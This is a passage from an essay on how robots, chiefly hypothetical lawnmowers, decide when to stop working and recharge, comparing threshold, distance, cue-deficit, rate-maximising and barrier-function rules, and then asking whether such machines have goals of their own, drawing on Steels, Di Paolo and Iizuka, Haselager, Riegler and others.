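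With its blade off, C draws 15 watts and drives at 0.4 metres a second, so it uses one watt-hour every 96 metres. If it turns back with 10% of its 50 watt-hours left, it can drive 480 metres. If the dock is 600 metres away, it stops 120 metres short.

The designer could raise the threshold to 25%, which is just enough for the furthest row. But then C also turns back at 25% when it is only 48 metres from the dock and arrives with 12 watt-hours left, enough for another 29 minutes of mowing.

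A better rule makes the threshold grow with distance. The mower keeps working only while

E ≥ k × d

where E is its charge, d is its distance from the dock and k is the energy it needs for each metre, plus a margin. With a margin of half as much again, k is one watt-hour for every 64 metres. The table compares the charge C would have left on reaching the dock under each rule.

| Distance to dock | Energy for the drive | Left with 10% threshold | Left with 25% threshold | Left with distance rule |
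|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 m | 0.5 Wh | 4.5 Wh | 12 Wh | 0.25 Wh |
| 480 m | 5 Wh | 0 | 7.5 Wh | 2.5 Wh |
| 600 m | 6.25 Wh | Stranded | 6.25 Wh | 3.1 Wh |
| 1,200 m | 12.5 Wh | Stranded | 0 | 6.25 Wh |

The mower also has to account for its next strip of grass, which may take it further from the charger. Wawerla's version of the rule uses the distance to the next work site plus the distance from there to the charger.

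The distance rule can still strand the mower if d is the straight-line distance to the dock. At 600 metres, C turns back with 9.4 watt-hours left, enough to drive 900 metres. If a fence makes the route back a kilometre long, C stops 100 metres short of the dock.

Nor is k constant. Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, model a robot's power at speed v as m₀ + m₁v + m₂v². Dividing by v gives the energy per metre:

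k = m₀/v + m₁ + m₂v

The energy needed to travel a given distance is lowest at speed v = √(m₀/m₂). A mower that drives home slowly to save its battery may use more energy, because its sensors and computer draw power (m₀) for longer.

### Need and opportunity

Neither threshold depends on the state of the grass or makes the mower top up when it happens to pass the dock. McFarland and Spier's rule takes account of both the grass and the nearness of the dock. For each activity, the robot multiplies a deficit by a cue. The deficit is how far an essential variable, or the work, has fallen behind. The cue is how strongly the robot's sensors indicate that it could reduce that deficit here and now. The robot then does the activity with the larger product.

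Suppose we score everything from 0 to 1. The lawn's deficit is 0.4 and the long grass ahead gives a cue of 0.9, so mowing scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The battery's deficit is 0.6 and the dock's beacon has a strength of 0.5, so charging scores 0.30 and the mower keeps mowing. If its path brings it closer to the dock and the beacon's strength rises to 0.7, charging scores 0.42 and the mower docks. It would also dock without coming closer if the battery's deficit reached 0.8, because charging would then score 0.40.

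The rule fails when the mower is behind a shed and detects no beacon. The cue is then zero, and zero times any deficit is zero, so the mower works until its battery runs out. Wawerla explains that Spier solved this with an "ambient cue", a minimum cue value that represents the assumption that there is fuel somewhere.

A minimum above zero is not always enough. With an ambient cue of 0.2, charging can never score more than 0.2, and in this example the mower still runs flat. With 0.4, it starts to look for the dock when its battery is down to 10%. But if the owner goes on holiday and the lawn's deficit rises to 0.5, mowing scores 0.45 and the mower again works until it stops. On this scale, the designer also has to limit how high the work can score.

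Spier and McFarland compared the rule with four others in simulation. By Wawerla's account, it did very well in every environment, and only one of the others beat it, in a world with scattered resources and short-sighted robots. Wawerla also noticed that the crudest strategy, consuming whatever was nearest, did well. So the multiplication may matter less than taking fuel when it is close.

### Getting more work done

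Wawerla and his supervisor Richard Vaughan borrowed a rule from theories of how animals forage. Their robot had to visit a list of places in order. It could recharge at one station, or stop anywhere and use slow solar panels. At each place, it compared the net energy per hour it would gain by going to the charger immediately with what it would gain by going later, and it went immediately only if that gave the best rate.

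Mower C on the solar farm shows why this helps. Suppose it passes five metres from its dock with a half-full battery, on its way to a strip 600 metres away. If it charges now, it gains about 25 watt-hours in 38 minutes, a rate of 39 watts. If it waits until it has 10 watt-hours left at the far end, the round trip takes 50 minutes and uses 12.5 watt-hours. Including the trip, it gains a net 34 watt-hours in about two hours, a rate of 17 watts. It should therefore dock now, although the distance rule would have it drive past.

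In one simulated example with five work sites, the fixed threshold took 6,955 seconds, the distance rule 5,742 and the rate-maximiser 4,544. The best possible plan, found by searching through all of them, took 4,446 seconds. Over 83,300 trials with 20 sites each, the rate-maximiser's average error was about a twentieth of the distance rule's and an eightieth of the fixed threshold's. The rate-maximiser still did best when Wawerla made the robot's estimates of what travel would require wrong by up to 70%.

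These trials measured lost time rather than survival. The simulated robot could always unfold its solar panels, so a bad decision delayed it but never stranded it. Wawerla set the fixed threshold cautiously, to suit the site furthest from the charger. A maker who cared only about getting every mower home could still reasonably prefer that threshold.

Maximising the rate of energy intake also ignores when the work gets done. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, consider work that loses value with time, such as a rescue. Each second of delay multiplies its value by β, a number slightly below 1. Let R₀ be the value of the first work session and T the length of a whole cycle. The next session is worth R₀βᵀ, the one after that R₀β²ᵀ, and so on, which adds up to

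R₀ / (1 − βᵀ)

The robot could instead spend the energy for its drive home on extra work, worth R₊, and then stop for good. It should go home only if all its later sessions together are worth more than this bonus:

R₀βᵀ / (1 − βᵀ) > R₊

So the robot should turn back with just enough charge to get home, or not turn back at all. For the simulated robot, the better choice changed at β = 0.9979, where work loses half its value every five and a half minutes. Mowing a lawn is rarely that urgent. But the mower should keep working until its battery runs out if guests arrive in half an hour and the owner doesn't mind carrying it indoors.

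They also found that a robot shouldn't always charge fully. When work lost half its value in about 39 minutes, the best charging time was 1,219 seconds in the model and 1,170 seconds in the simulation. By their figures for current and capacity, either is about a quarter of a full charge.

Wawerla and Vaughan add that a rational robot and its owner are indifferent to how long the robot lasts, and call this a key difference from animals. Wawerla's later thesis weakens this contrast by comparing a robot that runs its battery flat with the Pacific salmon, which breeds once and dies. Animals can also put something ahead of their own survival, though for the salmon this is producing offspring rather than finishing a job.

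### Guaranteeing the charge

Some newer controllers come with a mathematical proof that the battery won't run out. Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, start with any task and the command û that it would send to the motors. At each moment their controller sends the command u that is closest to û, among those that will keep the charge between a minimum and a maximum:

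minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to E(min) ≤ E ≤ E(max)

To enforce the limits, they use a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe range and zero at its edges. Here it is

h = (E(max) − E)(E − E(min))

The controller must not let h fall faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as h does. Similarly, a driver who keeps their speed proportional to the distance left before a wall never hits it.

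Steering affects the robot's charge only indirectly, by changing its position, which determines whether it charges. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore apply the same kind of condition a second time, to the rate at which h changes. They also assume that the motors always draw their maximum power, so a real battery lasts longer than the model's.

In a test of the method, seven small wheeled robots spread out to watch over an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, with wireless chargers along one side. The robots left their posts to recharge, and every battery stayed within its limits, but coverage was worse whenever some of the robots were away. In simulation, robots visited the charger less often when a further condition made them charge fully before leaving.

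The proof holds only if the model is accurate. The robots need to know where they can charge, so a proof about a charger at the edge of the arena no longer applies if somebody moves the charger. Fouad and colleagues also assume a charger at a known place, but their robot doesn't need a map of the area beforehand. Planning software keeps recalculating the route home as the robot maps its surroundings, and their controller uses that route, so it can handle the fence that made the simple distance rule fail. They tested the controller in simulation and on a real rover, but they still assume that obstacles don't move.

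Recent work extends these guarantees to teams. *Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025) gives each robot three modes (covering an area, returning and charging) and sets the conditions for switching between them so that no robot runs out of energy. Robots that share a charger must also not all arrive together. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) proves conditions under which they return with enough energy and far enough apart in time, even if the central computer fails.

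### Telling the rules apart

A tester who can't read the program can still find out roughly which rule a mower follows:

| Rule | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Runs the mower down near the dock, then far away | It turns back at the same charge both times |
| Distance rule | Does the same | It turns back with more charge when it is far away |
| Cue times deficit | Covers the dock's beacon, then uncovers it | It carries on, then turns back when the beacon reappears |
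| Rate-maximiser | Lets it pass the dock half charged, with its next job near or far | It docks early only if the next job is far away |
| Time-discounted work | Marks the job as urgent | It leaves the dock before its battery is full |

### Toda's fungus-eater

Much of this research goes back to a thought experiment by the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda. In the early 1960s he complained that psychology studied memory, perception and other faculties in isolation, and he proposed studying a whole creature, even a simple one. His "solitary fungus-eater" is a robot on a distant planet that earns a reward for collecting uranium ore. It runs on a fungus that grows there. Everything it does, including thinking, uses up fungus, and it dies if its store runs out.

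The robot is too far away for anyone to steer or refuel it, so it has to decide for itself when to stop mining and look for food. Toda wanted people to operate such a robot remotely while psychologists watched how they decided.

Wawerla found two problems with the story. The robot's store has no upper limit, so it could gather all the fungus first and then mine until it died, making only one decision in its life. It also doesn't matter when the ore arrives, so the robot could just as well sleep today and mine tomorrow. Pfeifer fixed the second problem by having the owner dismiss any robot that mined too slowly. A mower avoids both problems because its battery is small and the grass keeps growing.

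Toda and a colleague later turned the story into a game, which was easier to analyse but lost much of the conflict. In one version, the player has food for nine of 31 rounds. Each round turns up fungus with a probability of 0.4 and uranium with a probability of 0.5, and a fungus feeds the robot for three rounds. A player who always chooses uranium still gets the fungus when it appears without uranium, which happens in a fifth of rounds, or about six times in a full game. About seven fungi would be enough to survive, so a player can nearly keep the robot fed without ever choosing food over uranium. A mower without solar panels can't charge by accident while it mows.

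### Early robots that fed themselves

Grey Walter had already built robots with this problem in Bristol in the late 1940s. His tortoises headed for moderate light and turned away from bright light. Their hutch contained charging contacts and a bright lamp, which kept a tortoise with full batteries away. As the batteries ran down, the tortoise's amplifier became less sensitive, so the lamp no longer repelled it and it drove in. Once it had recharged, the lamp repelled it again and it left.

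The falling voltage itself changed how the tortoise reacted to light, and no part of the circuit compared the charge with a threshold. The design is elegant, but it may not have worked very well. *Models of robotic feeding, choice, and the survival mechanism* (Tucker, 2014) quotes the historian of robotics Owen Holland, who refers only to the tortoises' "claimed ability" to keep their batteries charged.

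In the early 1960s, engineers at Johns Hopkins University built a robot known as the Hopkins Beast. It roamed the laboratory's corridors and, when its batteries ran low, looked for an ordinary wall socket and plugged itself in. Transistor circuits controlled it, and it had no programmable computer. The tortoises needed a hutch Walter had prepared, whereas the Beast used sockets installed for other purposes. It therefore depended less on a single supply than mower C, which can use only its own dock, but it still needed sockets within its reach.

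### The Brussels robots

In the 1990s, Luc Steels and McFarland built a small "ecosystem" in Brussels in which robots had to work for their electricity. Steels describes it in *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*. The robots, built from Lego, recharged at a station marked by a blue light. The station had two discs on poles, and when a robot drove between them, rods on its top and bottom touched the discs and current flowed.

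Boxes with yellow lamps stood elsewhere in the arena and drew on the same limited supply. When all the lamps were fully on, they drained the station. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking against its box repeatedly, but the lamp slowly brightened again. In *The origins of intelligence in artificial systems*, Steels calls the lamps parasites. Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* describes knocking them out as a working task "which is paid in energy".

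Two motivations, which were numbers in the program, linked the robot's needs to its movements. One rose as the robot's charge fell, and strengthened the robot's attraction to blue light. The other rose when the robot still needed energy but the station had little left, and strengthened its attraction to yellow light. Bumping into the boxes lowered this second number.

The program never selected one behaviour and switched off the rest. Moving forward, avoiding obstacles, following either light and halting to charge all ran at once, and the program added their effects on each wheel. Some useful behaviour came out of this that nobody had programmed:

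- *Parking.* The blue light drew the robot towards the station. If it hit the side, its obstacle avoidance made it back off, and the light drew it in again, until it ended up between the discs.
- *Leaving.* As the battery filled, it drew less current. The signal to halt weakened, and the ordinary tendency to move forward carried the robot out.
- *Attacking the lamps.* The yellow light drew the robot into the box and the bump sent it back, over and over, until the lamp was dim. Nobody had set the number of knocks.

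Observers who didn't know the design thought the robots were cooperating. One robot would charge while another dimmed the lamps, which helped them both, but the program contained no instruction to cooperate. Steels writes that he arranged the experiment so that a robot could not survive alone. He also reports that the system works with one robot as well as with two, so it is unclear how strictly this condition held.

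The experiment shows that a robot can manage its work-refuel cycle without a rule for when to stop working, so the rules above are only one way to pass the test. A tester who saw one of these robots park would probably assume it had a parking program, which is the mistake Braitenberg warned about. However, the robots were in an arena that suited them, with coloured lights over everything that mattered.

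### Robots that change their own batteries

Charging takes time, and some robots avoid most of the wait by swapping batteries. The marXbot, a small research robot that engineers in Lausanne presented in 2010, drove up to a station that pulled out its empty battery and pushed in a full one. An onboard capacitor kept the robot running during the swap.

Some humanoid robots can now change their own batteries. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed its Walker S2 removing a battery from its own back, placing it in a charging rack and fitting a fresh one. UBTech says the change takes about three minutes. The robot has two batteries, so one powers it while it changes the other. Boston Dynamics presented a production version of its humanoid Atlas in January 2026. The company says that the battery lasts about four hours and that the robot walks to a station, changes its own batteries and goes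 back to work.

If mower C could swap its battery in three minutes, it would spend about 91% of each cycle mowing, compared with 58% now. The choice of rule would also matter less, because each visit would take so little time.

Swapping a battery requires better hands and eyes than docking, but the rack and C's dock both run on mains power. Swapping also doesn't make the decision to refuel more sophisticated, since a humanoid that walks to the rack at a fixed 20% charge follows the same rule as a cheap mower. Fitting a fresh battery is relevant to repair because the robot handles one of its own parts, but in a routine swap the old battery is only empty, not worn out.

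### What the switching shows

Steels wrote that "the primary goal of an autonomous agent is to sustain itself". If he is right, a machine that stops working to recharge is doing what matters most for an agent, and mower C already does this several times a day.

A sceptic would reply that a low-battery rule is just another programmed instruction. A laptop saves its files and shuts down at 5% battery, and we don't take that as evidence that it wants to live. Describing the rule in psychological terms doesn't make it better evidence. Tucker proposes a circuit that compares a robot's power levels and sets its "mood" to normal, seeking, charging or distressed, and writes that this makes the robot aware that it can control its own survival. The circuit would make the robot behave differently when its power was low, but C's threshold has the same effect on C.

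In later simulations, which Wawerla describes, Steels gave a robot some basic behaviours but no rules for when to use them, so no programmer had told it when to recharge. The robot tried random links between its sensors and these behaviours, and kept the links that raised its typical energy level. Andreas Birk, who worked on the same ecosystem, objected that energy averaged over a trial changes too slowly to save a robot in danger. He added a faster signal, a jump in power use, which can happen when a robot pushes against a wall.

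But Steels still chose energy as the measure of success, much as Ashby chose the limits for his homeostat. Wawerla and Vaughan's result also counts against treating recharging as a sign of a primary goal. Their robot uses the same calculation to return to its charger when later work is worth enough and to let its battery run out when it isn't. For that robot, staying charged is a means to getting work done. A tester who saw it only on ordinary days would see it recharge every time and could easily conclude that it works in order to stay charged.

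In *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) set a much stricter standard for autonomy than Steels does. For them, an autonomous system results from processes that sustain themselves and form its identity "under precarious circumstances". When C's battery runs flat, C stays intact and works again once someone charges it, whereas a sheep that has starved to death can't be revived with food. Good timing therefore shows that a machine can manage a resource, which A and B can't do, but not whether it has a goal of its own in doing so.

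### Verdicts on mowers C, D and E

*Mower C* passes the test on its own lawn. Even a fixed threshold of 25% leaves it enough charge to drive 1,200 metres, so most of its reserve is for finding the dock. On a large or fenced site, it would need the distance rule, calculated along a route it can drive. If someone removes the dock, the mower will run out of charge whatever rule it uses to time its return.

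*Mower D* doesn't have to travel to a dock, but it has to track the sunlight and the time of day. With the panels assumed earlier, it gains charge while mowing only when the sunlight exceeds about 370 watts per square metre. Between about 30 and 370, it has to stop mowing to gain charge. A fixed threshold of 25% would leave it flat after about six hours of darkness, so its threshold has to rise to about half a charge towards evening. Mistakes are less serious for D than for C, because if D runs flat in the open and its panels can restart the controller, it will start again in the morning sun. D passes if it keeps a reserve for the night and doesn't stop under a tree.

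*Mower E* collects its fuel by mowing, much as the Brussels robots got their current by dimming lamps. It rarely has to choose between mowing and gathering fuel, but it must still choose where to mow. In foraging theory, an animal should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to its average rate for the whole trip, including travel. Wawerla points out that this rule fails when the store is nearly full, because the forager has too little room for what it would gather at the next patch.

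E also has to keep enough electricity to process its food. On the earlier figures, pressing 100 grams of dry grass takes 10 watt-hours and yields about 110 watt-hours. If E's battery falls to 8 watt-hours and its press needs a full batch, the battery will run flat before E can process the grass, even if its hopper is full. A version of E that burns its clippings could pass if it always stopped to make fuel before its battery got that low. The digesting version can't pass with cells like those in EcoBot-II, because it would run short of electricity no matter when it chose to refuel.

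## Finding out whose goals the machine pursues

Mower C recharges in good time, but we can't tell from its timing what the recharging is for. C may charge in order to mow, as its maker intended, or it may just mow between charges. To decide, we have to find out which activity depends on the other.

A thing serves a goal if someone uses it to bring about a result they want. A spade serves the goal of digging a hole, but it doesn't have that goal, because it can't correct a badly aimed push. A system has a goal, at least in a weak sense, if it acts to bring about a result and corrects itself when it falls short. The disturbance test detects goals of this kind. People disagree about what else it takes for a goal to be the system's own.

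Mower C serves its owner's goal of short grass, but it doesn't have that goal even in the weak sense because, like B, it never measures the grass. The goals it does have are narrower, such as staying inside the wire and keeping enough charge to reach its dock. Below, "cutting" includes all the driving C does on its schedule, even if the grass gets no shorter.

### What each activity is for

If we keep asking what an activity is for, the answers end in different places for the mower and the sheep.

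| Activity | What it does for mower C | What it does for the sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the lawn | Reaches more ground to cut | Reaches grass she can eat |
| Cutting grass | Keeps the lawn short for the owner | Feeds her |
| Taking in energy | Allows more cutting | Keeps her alive |
| Staying in one piece | Allows more cutting | Lets her go on living and breeding |

Everything C does leads to cutting, and the reason for cutting lies outside the machine, in its owner's wish for a tidy lawn. The sheep bites off grass to eat it, and the short lawn is a by-product. The owner of a solar farm pays for that by-product, so a ewe grazing under the panels also serves a goal that she doesn't have.

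### The conflict test

We can check this ordering by making cutting compete with staying charged and seeing which gives way.

The obvious test, seeing what C does when its battery runs low halfway across the lawn, can't show whether C puts charging ahead of cutting. C stops cutting and drives home to charge, but it would do the same if it needed the charge only to carry on cutting. Similarly, a taxi driver who stops for petrol with a passenger in the back doesn't care more about petrol than about the fare.

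A better trial makes cutting use up charge that C can't replace. Suppose we switch off the dock's power while C is docked with a full battery. C can stay there in standby for 25 hours. If it goes out on schedule instead, it mows for an hour and a half and returns with 11 watt-hours, enough to last about another five and a half hours. C goes out, but this might only mean that it can't detect that the dock has no power, so we would learn more by testing a mower that can detect this.

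A simpler test is to satisfy one need completely and see what happens next. If we give C, the mower, a full battery, it goes back to cutting as soon as its schedule allows. If we fill the ewe with hay, she stops grazing and lies down to chew the cud, however long the grass is. This is good evidence that C charges in order to cut grass, while the ewe cuts it in order to feed herself.

The conflict test shows how goals rank, but not whose they are. A ewe with a newborn lamb may confront a dog she would otherwise run from. She puts the lamb ahead of her own safety, but protecting it is still her goal.

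### The reassignment test

Here we ask whether the owner could replace the machine's top goal without changing anything else. C's owner can do this easily by replacing the blade with a camera that runs by itself, which makes C a machine for photographing hedgehogs. It still stays inside the same wire and returns to the same dock, with no change to its program. The recharging rule is harder to do without because every job needs it. If the owner deletes it, C stops on the lawn within two hours.

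A farmer can also change a ewe's purpose without changing the ewe, for example by keeping her for wool one year and using her to clear the ground under solar panels the next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the example of a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. If someone moves it to Panama to take a local coin of the same size and weight, accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

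But the farmer can't replace the ewe's goal of feeding herself with a goal of clearing thistles without changing the rest of her. Her teeth, gut and daily routine all help her feed, and all depend on her feeding. Some of a sheep's other goals are easier to separate. Castrating a ram removes most of his interest in mating, but he still eats and stays with the flock.

Di Paolo and Iizuka describe a simulated agent that clearly fails this test. It moves left and right under falling shapes, which it detects with simple on-off sensors. It catches circles and avoids diamonds when an outside signal is 0, and does the reverse when the signal is 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time over a fairly large range of sizes. Catching circles is hardly the agent's own goal if an experimenter can reverse it by switching one signal, without changing the agent's body or network.

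The test can also go wrong. If a careless programmer tangled C's mowing code with its docking code, nobody could replace one without breaking the other, but this wouldn't make mowing C's own goal. So when a goal is hard to replace, the tester has to find out why. The ewe's goal is hard to replace because the rest of her depends on the food she gets by pursuing it.

### The origin test

The remaining test is to find out where a goal came from. We can trace every number in C to a person. An engineer chose the battery level at which it turns back, and the owner chose the hours. The ewe's goals come from natural selection, from thousands of years of breeding by farmers, and from her own life, since a lamb learns partly from its mother which plants to eat.

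Under the simplest version of the test, a goal from outside can't be the machine's own. The philosopher Margaret Boden's account of autonomy suggests a version that allows for degrees. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, explains Boden's three questions about the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour. Has the agent's own experience shaped them? Did they organize themselves, or did someone impose their design? Can the agent reflect on them and change them?

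For C, the answer to all three questions is no. A mower that learned over the summer where the grass grows fastest would get a partial yes on experience, though it would only have learned a better way to do its owner's job. The ewe does well on experience and self-organization, but we have little reason to think she reflects on her mechanisms.

Wheeler finds Boden's account useful but incomplete, because a fully autonomous agent must also be able to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it. He adds that explaining what makes a plan the agent's own presumably requires an account of the self. That is a reasonable demand to make of a person, but a sheep has no life-plan, so we need a less demanding account of ownership to say that her hunger is her own.

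### What would make a goal the machine's own

On one view, most talk of a robot's goals shouldn't be taken literally. *Autonomy*, a review by Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) of how researchers use the word, describes terms such as "purpose" and "agenda" in this field as generally "rather loose metaphors". Their example is Franklin's claim that the one overriding concern of any autonomous agent, whether a human or a thermostat, is what to do next. They distinguish behavioural autonomy, which a machine can have even if a designer fixed its identity, from constitutive autonomy, which requires the system to produce its own identity. The conflict test examines only behaviour, so it can't detect constitutive autonomy.

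Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complains that roboticists use "autonomous" so loosely that they have lost the sense it has in biology, philosophy and law, where an autonomous system makes its own laws. A self-regulating system only follows laws it already has. Mower C is self-regulating because it keeps its charge and position within limits it can't change. Ashby's homeostat is an intermediate case, since it replaces its connections when they fail but can't change the limits that define failure.

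Smithers gives a practical argument for building robots that make their own laws. The places where people live have a stable large-scale structure, but their details change constantly and unpredictably. Robots there often encounter new situations, and a designer can't write a rule for each one. This argument is persuasive for a robot in a busy street, but it gives much less reason to change mower C, which works on a wired lawn.

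In *The artificial life roots of artificial intelligence*, Steels (1994) defines success in his field as building physical agents that can maximize their self-preservation in a changing environment. *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (Steels, 1995) relates intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to its self-maintenance. Behaviour becomes more intelligent when the system can create and use representations, such as a map.

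By this standard, C's docking is a better sign of intelligence than its mowing, however well it mows. The Brussels robots meet the standard better than C does, because the work they did, dimming the lamps, left more electricity for them.

Others have since made similar arguments. Man and Damasio, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out whose goals these are. They think an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its highest goal. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, imagines a machine that recognizes threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one. It performs the task it was given but lacks what he calls self-concern, a tendency to bring about states in which it can go on maintaining itself. Self-concern in his sense doesn't require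 the system to have beliefs or feelings about itself.

Riegler uses the robotic lawnmower as an example of a machine whose goal people defined in advance. Its autonomy is "confined to finding the optimal chain of sub-goals", which includes deciding when to turn or recharge. He calls this s-autonomy (s for "sub-goal"). In e-autonomy (e for "emerging"), the system itself develops the laws that govern its behaviour.

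Riegler thinks that people who want more autonomous robots to do their chores face a paradox. An e-autonomous system, like the organisms in Powers's theory, controls its input rather than its output. An instruction only disturbs that input, and the system's own structure determines how it responds. The owner of a fully autonomous mower therefore couldn't simply tell it to cut the grass, because it might not do so if cutting the grass didn't serve its own goals.

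The philosopher Pim Haselager seeks a middle way between the roboticists' sense of autonomy and the philosophers' demand that an agent choose its own goals. The blog post *Autonomy* (2007) explains that he argues a system can own a goal it didn't choose if the goal matters to the system's success or failure. On his account, a robot's goals are its own when they arise from its body and control system continually working together to keep its internal state stable. A robot that regulates its energy therefore has a goal of its own, even though it can't choose to drop that goal. The account fits hunger well, because people don't choose to be hungry.

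Haselager's account also explains why a thermostat seems to have no goals of its own, since it keeps the room's temperature steady rather than maintaining itself. The account has a stranger result for mower C. Its only goal of its own would be to stay charged, and that would be a means to its owner's goal of cutting the grass.

### Evolution set the goals of animals

Dennett's work suggests an objection to the origin test. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says it is uncontested that all creatures' bodies are products of a design process, and he describes us as survival machines for our genes. If a goal that comes from outside a system can't be the system's own, then the ewe's hunger isn't hers either, because natural selection put it there and it helps to spread her genes.

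Breeding by people hasn't made a ewe's hunger or her fear of dogs any less her own. Farmers bred sheep to suit themselves, and many modern breeds have fleeces that keep growing until someone shears them. So we can't separate the ewe from C just by saying that C works for its owner, while the ewe works for no one because evolution isn't a person. Outside origin alone can't disqualify C's goals. The origin test works better as a source of evidence about who set a goal, how precisely they set it and whether they can still change it.

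A robot also doesn't gain its own goals just because evolution, rather than a programmer, produced its controller. In evolutionary robotics, a computer varies many controllers and keeps those that score best. *Autonomy* reports that this method increases autonomy by letting the programmer withdraw from designing the behaviour. Di Paolo and Iizuka explain that, instead of programming a robot to drive to a green light when its battery is low, a designer can select robots that keep their batteries charged in any way they can. These robots might find an energy source that the designer never thought of, but the designer still chose to reward them for staying charged.

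Di Paolo and Iizuka also found that this method can need more design work. They describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, who wanted robots to learn where a target was from the position of a lamp. In half the trials the target was beside the lamp, and in the other half it was far from the lamp. When the score counted only finding the target, the robots evolved to ignore the lamp and follow a fixed strategy, such as always going left, which worked half the time. Tuci and colleagues did not get robots that learned until they gave extra points, early on, for approaching the lamp.

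### A line of code can install a survival drive

The next objection applies to Steels and Haselager. Suppose an engineer adds a rule to C that says "never do anything that lowers your charge if you can avoid it". C then sits in its dock all summer while the grass grows. It passes the conflict test as a machine that puts itself first, but it is hard to believe that one line of code gave it goals of its own. The laptop that shuts down at 5% battery raises the same doubt.

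Haselager can answer that the laptop makes no continuing attempt to stay stable, because it only reacts when its battery is nearly empty. Steels can answer that C is safe in its dock only until the power fails, so a rule for staying there wouldn't preserve it in a changing environment. These replies deal with the simplest cases, but an engineer could write more rules, such as one for looking for another socket, and the objection would apply again.

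A better reply, from Di Paolo and Iizuka, is that adding goals as a separate function is the wrong way to produce autonomy. They demonstrate this with the agent that catches circles or diamonds. They added a circuit of two artificial neurons whose output sets the signal, instead of setting it from outside. The output rises and falls steadily until a shape comes into view, then settles at high or low, depending on where it was in its cycle.

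The agent now approaches some circles and avoids others, and does the same with diamonds. It seems to choose its own goals, and its choices depend on both its internal state and its surroundings. An observer might call it "capricious". But Di Paolo and Iizuka point out that the circuit could be in another room, controlling the agent remotely. They had only replaced a human controller with a module that controls the rest of the system. They conclude that autonomy is a property of how a system is organized, not a function it performs.

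We could do the same to mower C by fitting a card that switches it between mowing and photographing hedgehogs. C would become harder to predict, but the card could be in the owner's shed and send its commands by radio.

A ewe's hunger is her own more because she and her hypothalamus depend on each other than because she has no separate module for hunger. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, has a large part in controlling hunger. We could imagine putting it in another room too, so this argument might seem to apply to the ewe as well. But the hypothalamus dies if the ewe stops eating, so its signals help to keep it alive. The card in C doesn't depend on the machine in this way, and would be in perfect order after a month with a flat battery.

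Di Paolo and Iizuka's other model is more like an animal. A simulated wheeled robot can approach lamp A or lamp B. Each of its artificial neurons has one band of activity for each lamp, and if a neuron's activity falls outside both bands, its connections change until the activity returns to one of them. Di Paolo and Iizuka used artificial evolution to select robots whose neurons tended to stay in the A bands while the robot approached lamp A, and in the B bands while it approached lamp B.

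Over 100 rounds with both lamps present, one robot went to lamp B for about 25 rounds, then to lamp A for about 35, and then switched again. To test how firm its preference was, the researchers restarted the robot from the same internal state with the lamps in different places. At some points in the sequence it went to the same lamp almost regardless of where the lamps were, but when its preference was changing, its choice depended on their positions.

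Nothing in this controller stores the preference, so there is no module to move to another room and no single signal for an owner to switch. But Di Paolo and Iizuka don't consider the robot autonomous. They chose the bands, and the lamps matter to the robot only because the selection process linked them to its neurons. A sheep that never reached grass would die, but the robot would run just as long if it never reached a lamp.

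### Working dogs take orders

A sheepdog obeys its owner's whistles but is still an agent, so a creature can serve someone else's goals while also having its own. This example also challenges Riegler's claim that nobody could instruct a fully autonomous system.

Riegler raises the point himself, using the example of the horse, which now carries people instead of roaming the steppe. He answers that domestication rarely works. People have domesticated only 14 of 148 mammals, because a species has to meet six conditions. It must be cheap to feed, grow and breed quickly, breed in captivity, have a pleasant disposition, not panic easily, and live in a hierarchy that a human can lead. A machine doesn't share our ancestry and may not meet any of these conditions.

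This shows only that instructing an autonomous machine could be difficult, not impossible. Wheeler, following Dennett, notes that we can sometimes control a self-controlling thing without ending its autonomy, by controlling the outside factors to which it responds predictably. A shepherd controls a dog this way with whistles, praise and food. The whistle works because of what the dog already wants and has learned. The owner of mower C, by contrast, can change its schedule directly, without offering it anything.

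The dog is also a problem for Sims's view that a living system organizes all its other tasks around self-maintenance. Some sheepdogs go on working in hot weather until they collapse, and many young collies try to herd ducks or children before anyone has trained them. Herding is the dog's own goal, even when it endangers the dog. A defender of Sims could say that herding comes from hunting, which fed the dog's ancestors. That would explain where the goal came from, but not how herding helps keep today's dog alive. So self-maintenance may explain how a creature comes to have goals at all, but we can't use it to test whether a particular goal is the creature's own.

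Mower C works for its owner, but it could also have goals of its own. One way to check is to remove the owner's purposes and see what the system still does. On a day without work, the dog eats, sleeps, follows smells and looks for company. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe how an animal that has finished one activity can be open for a while to whatever happens next, so a passing event can start a new one. Robots evolved to seek a target tend to stay near it after they arrive. If we clear mower C's schedule, it charges its battery and stays in the dock.

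### Verdicts on C to F

*Mower C* serves its owner's goal of a short lawn but doesn't have that goal itself. Staying charged is the best candidate for a goal of its own, but it would count as one only on Haselager's account and perhaps Steels's. The conflict test shows that C stays charged in order to cut, and an engineer can change the threshold at will.

*Mower D* has the same goals as C. It gets its own energy, but that doesn't change what the energy is for. If the owner takes off its blade, D still moves from shade to sun and then returns to its rounds. It may then look more like a lizard than a tool, but its program hasn't changed.

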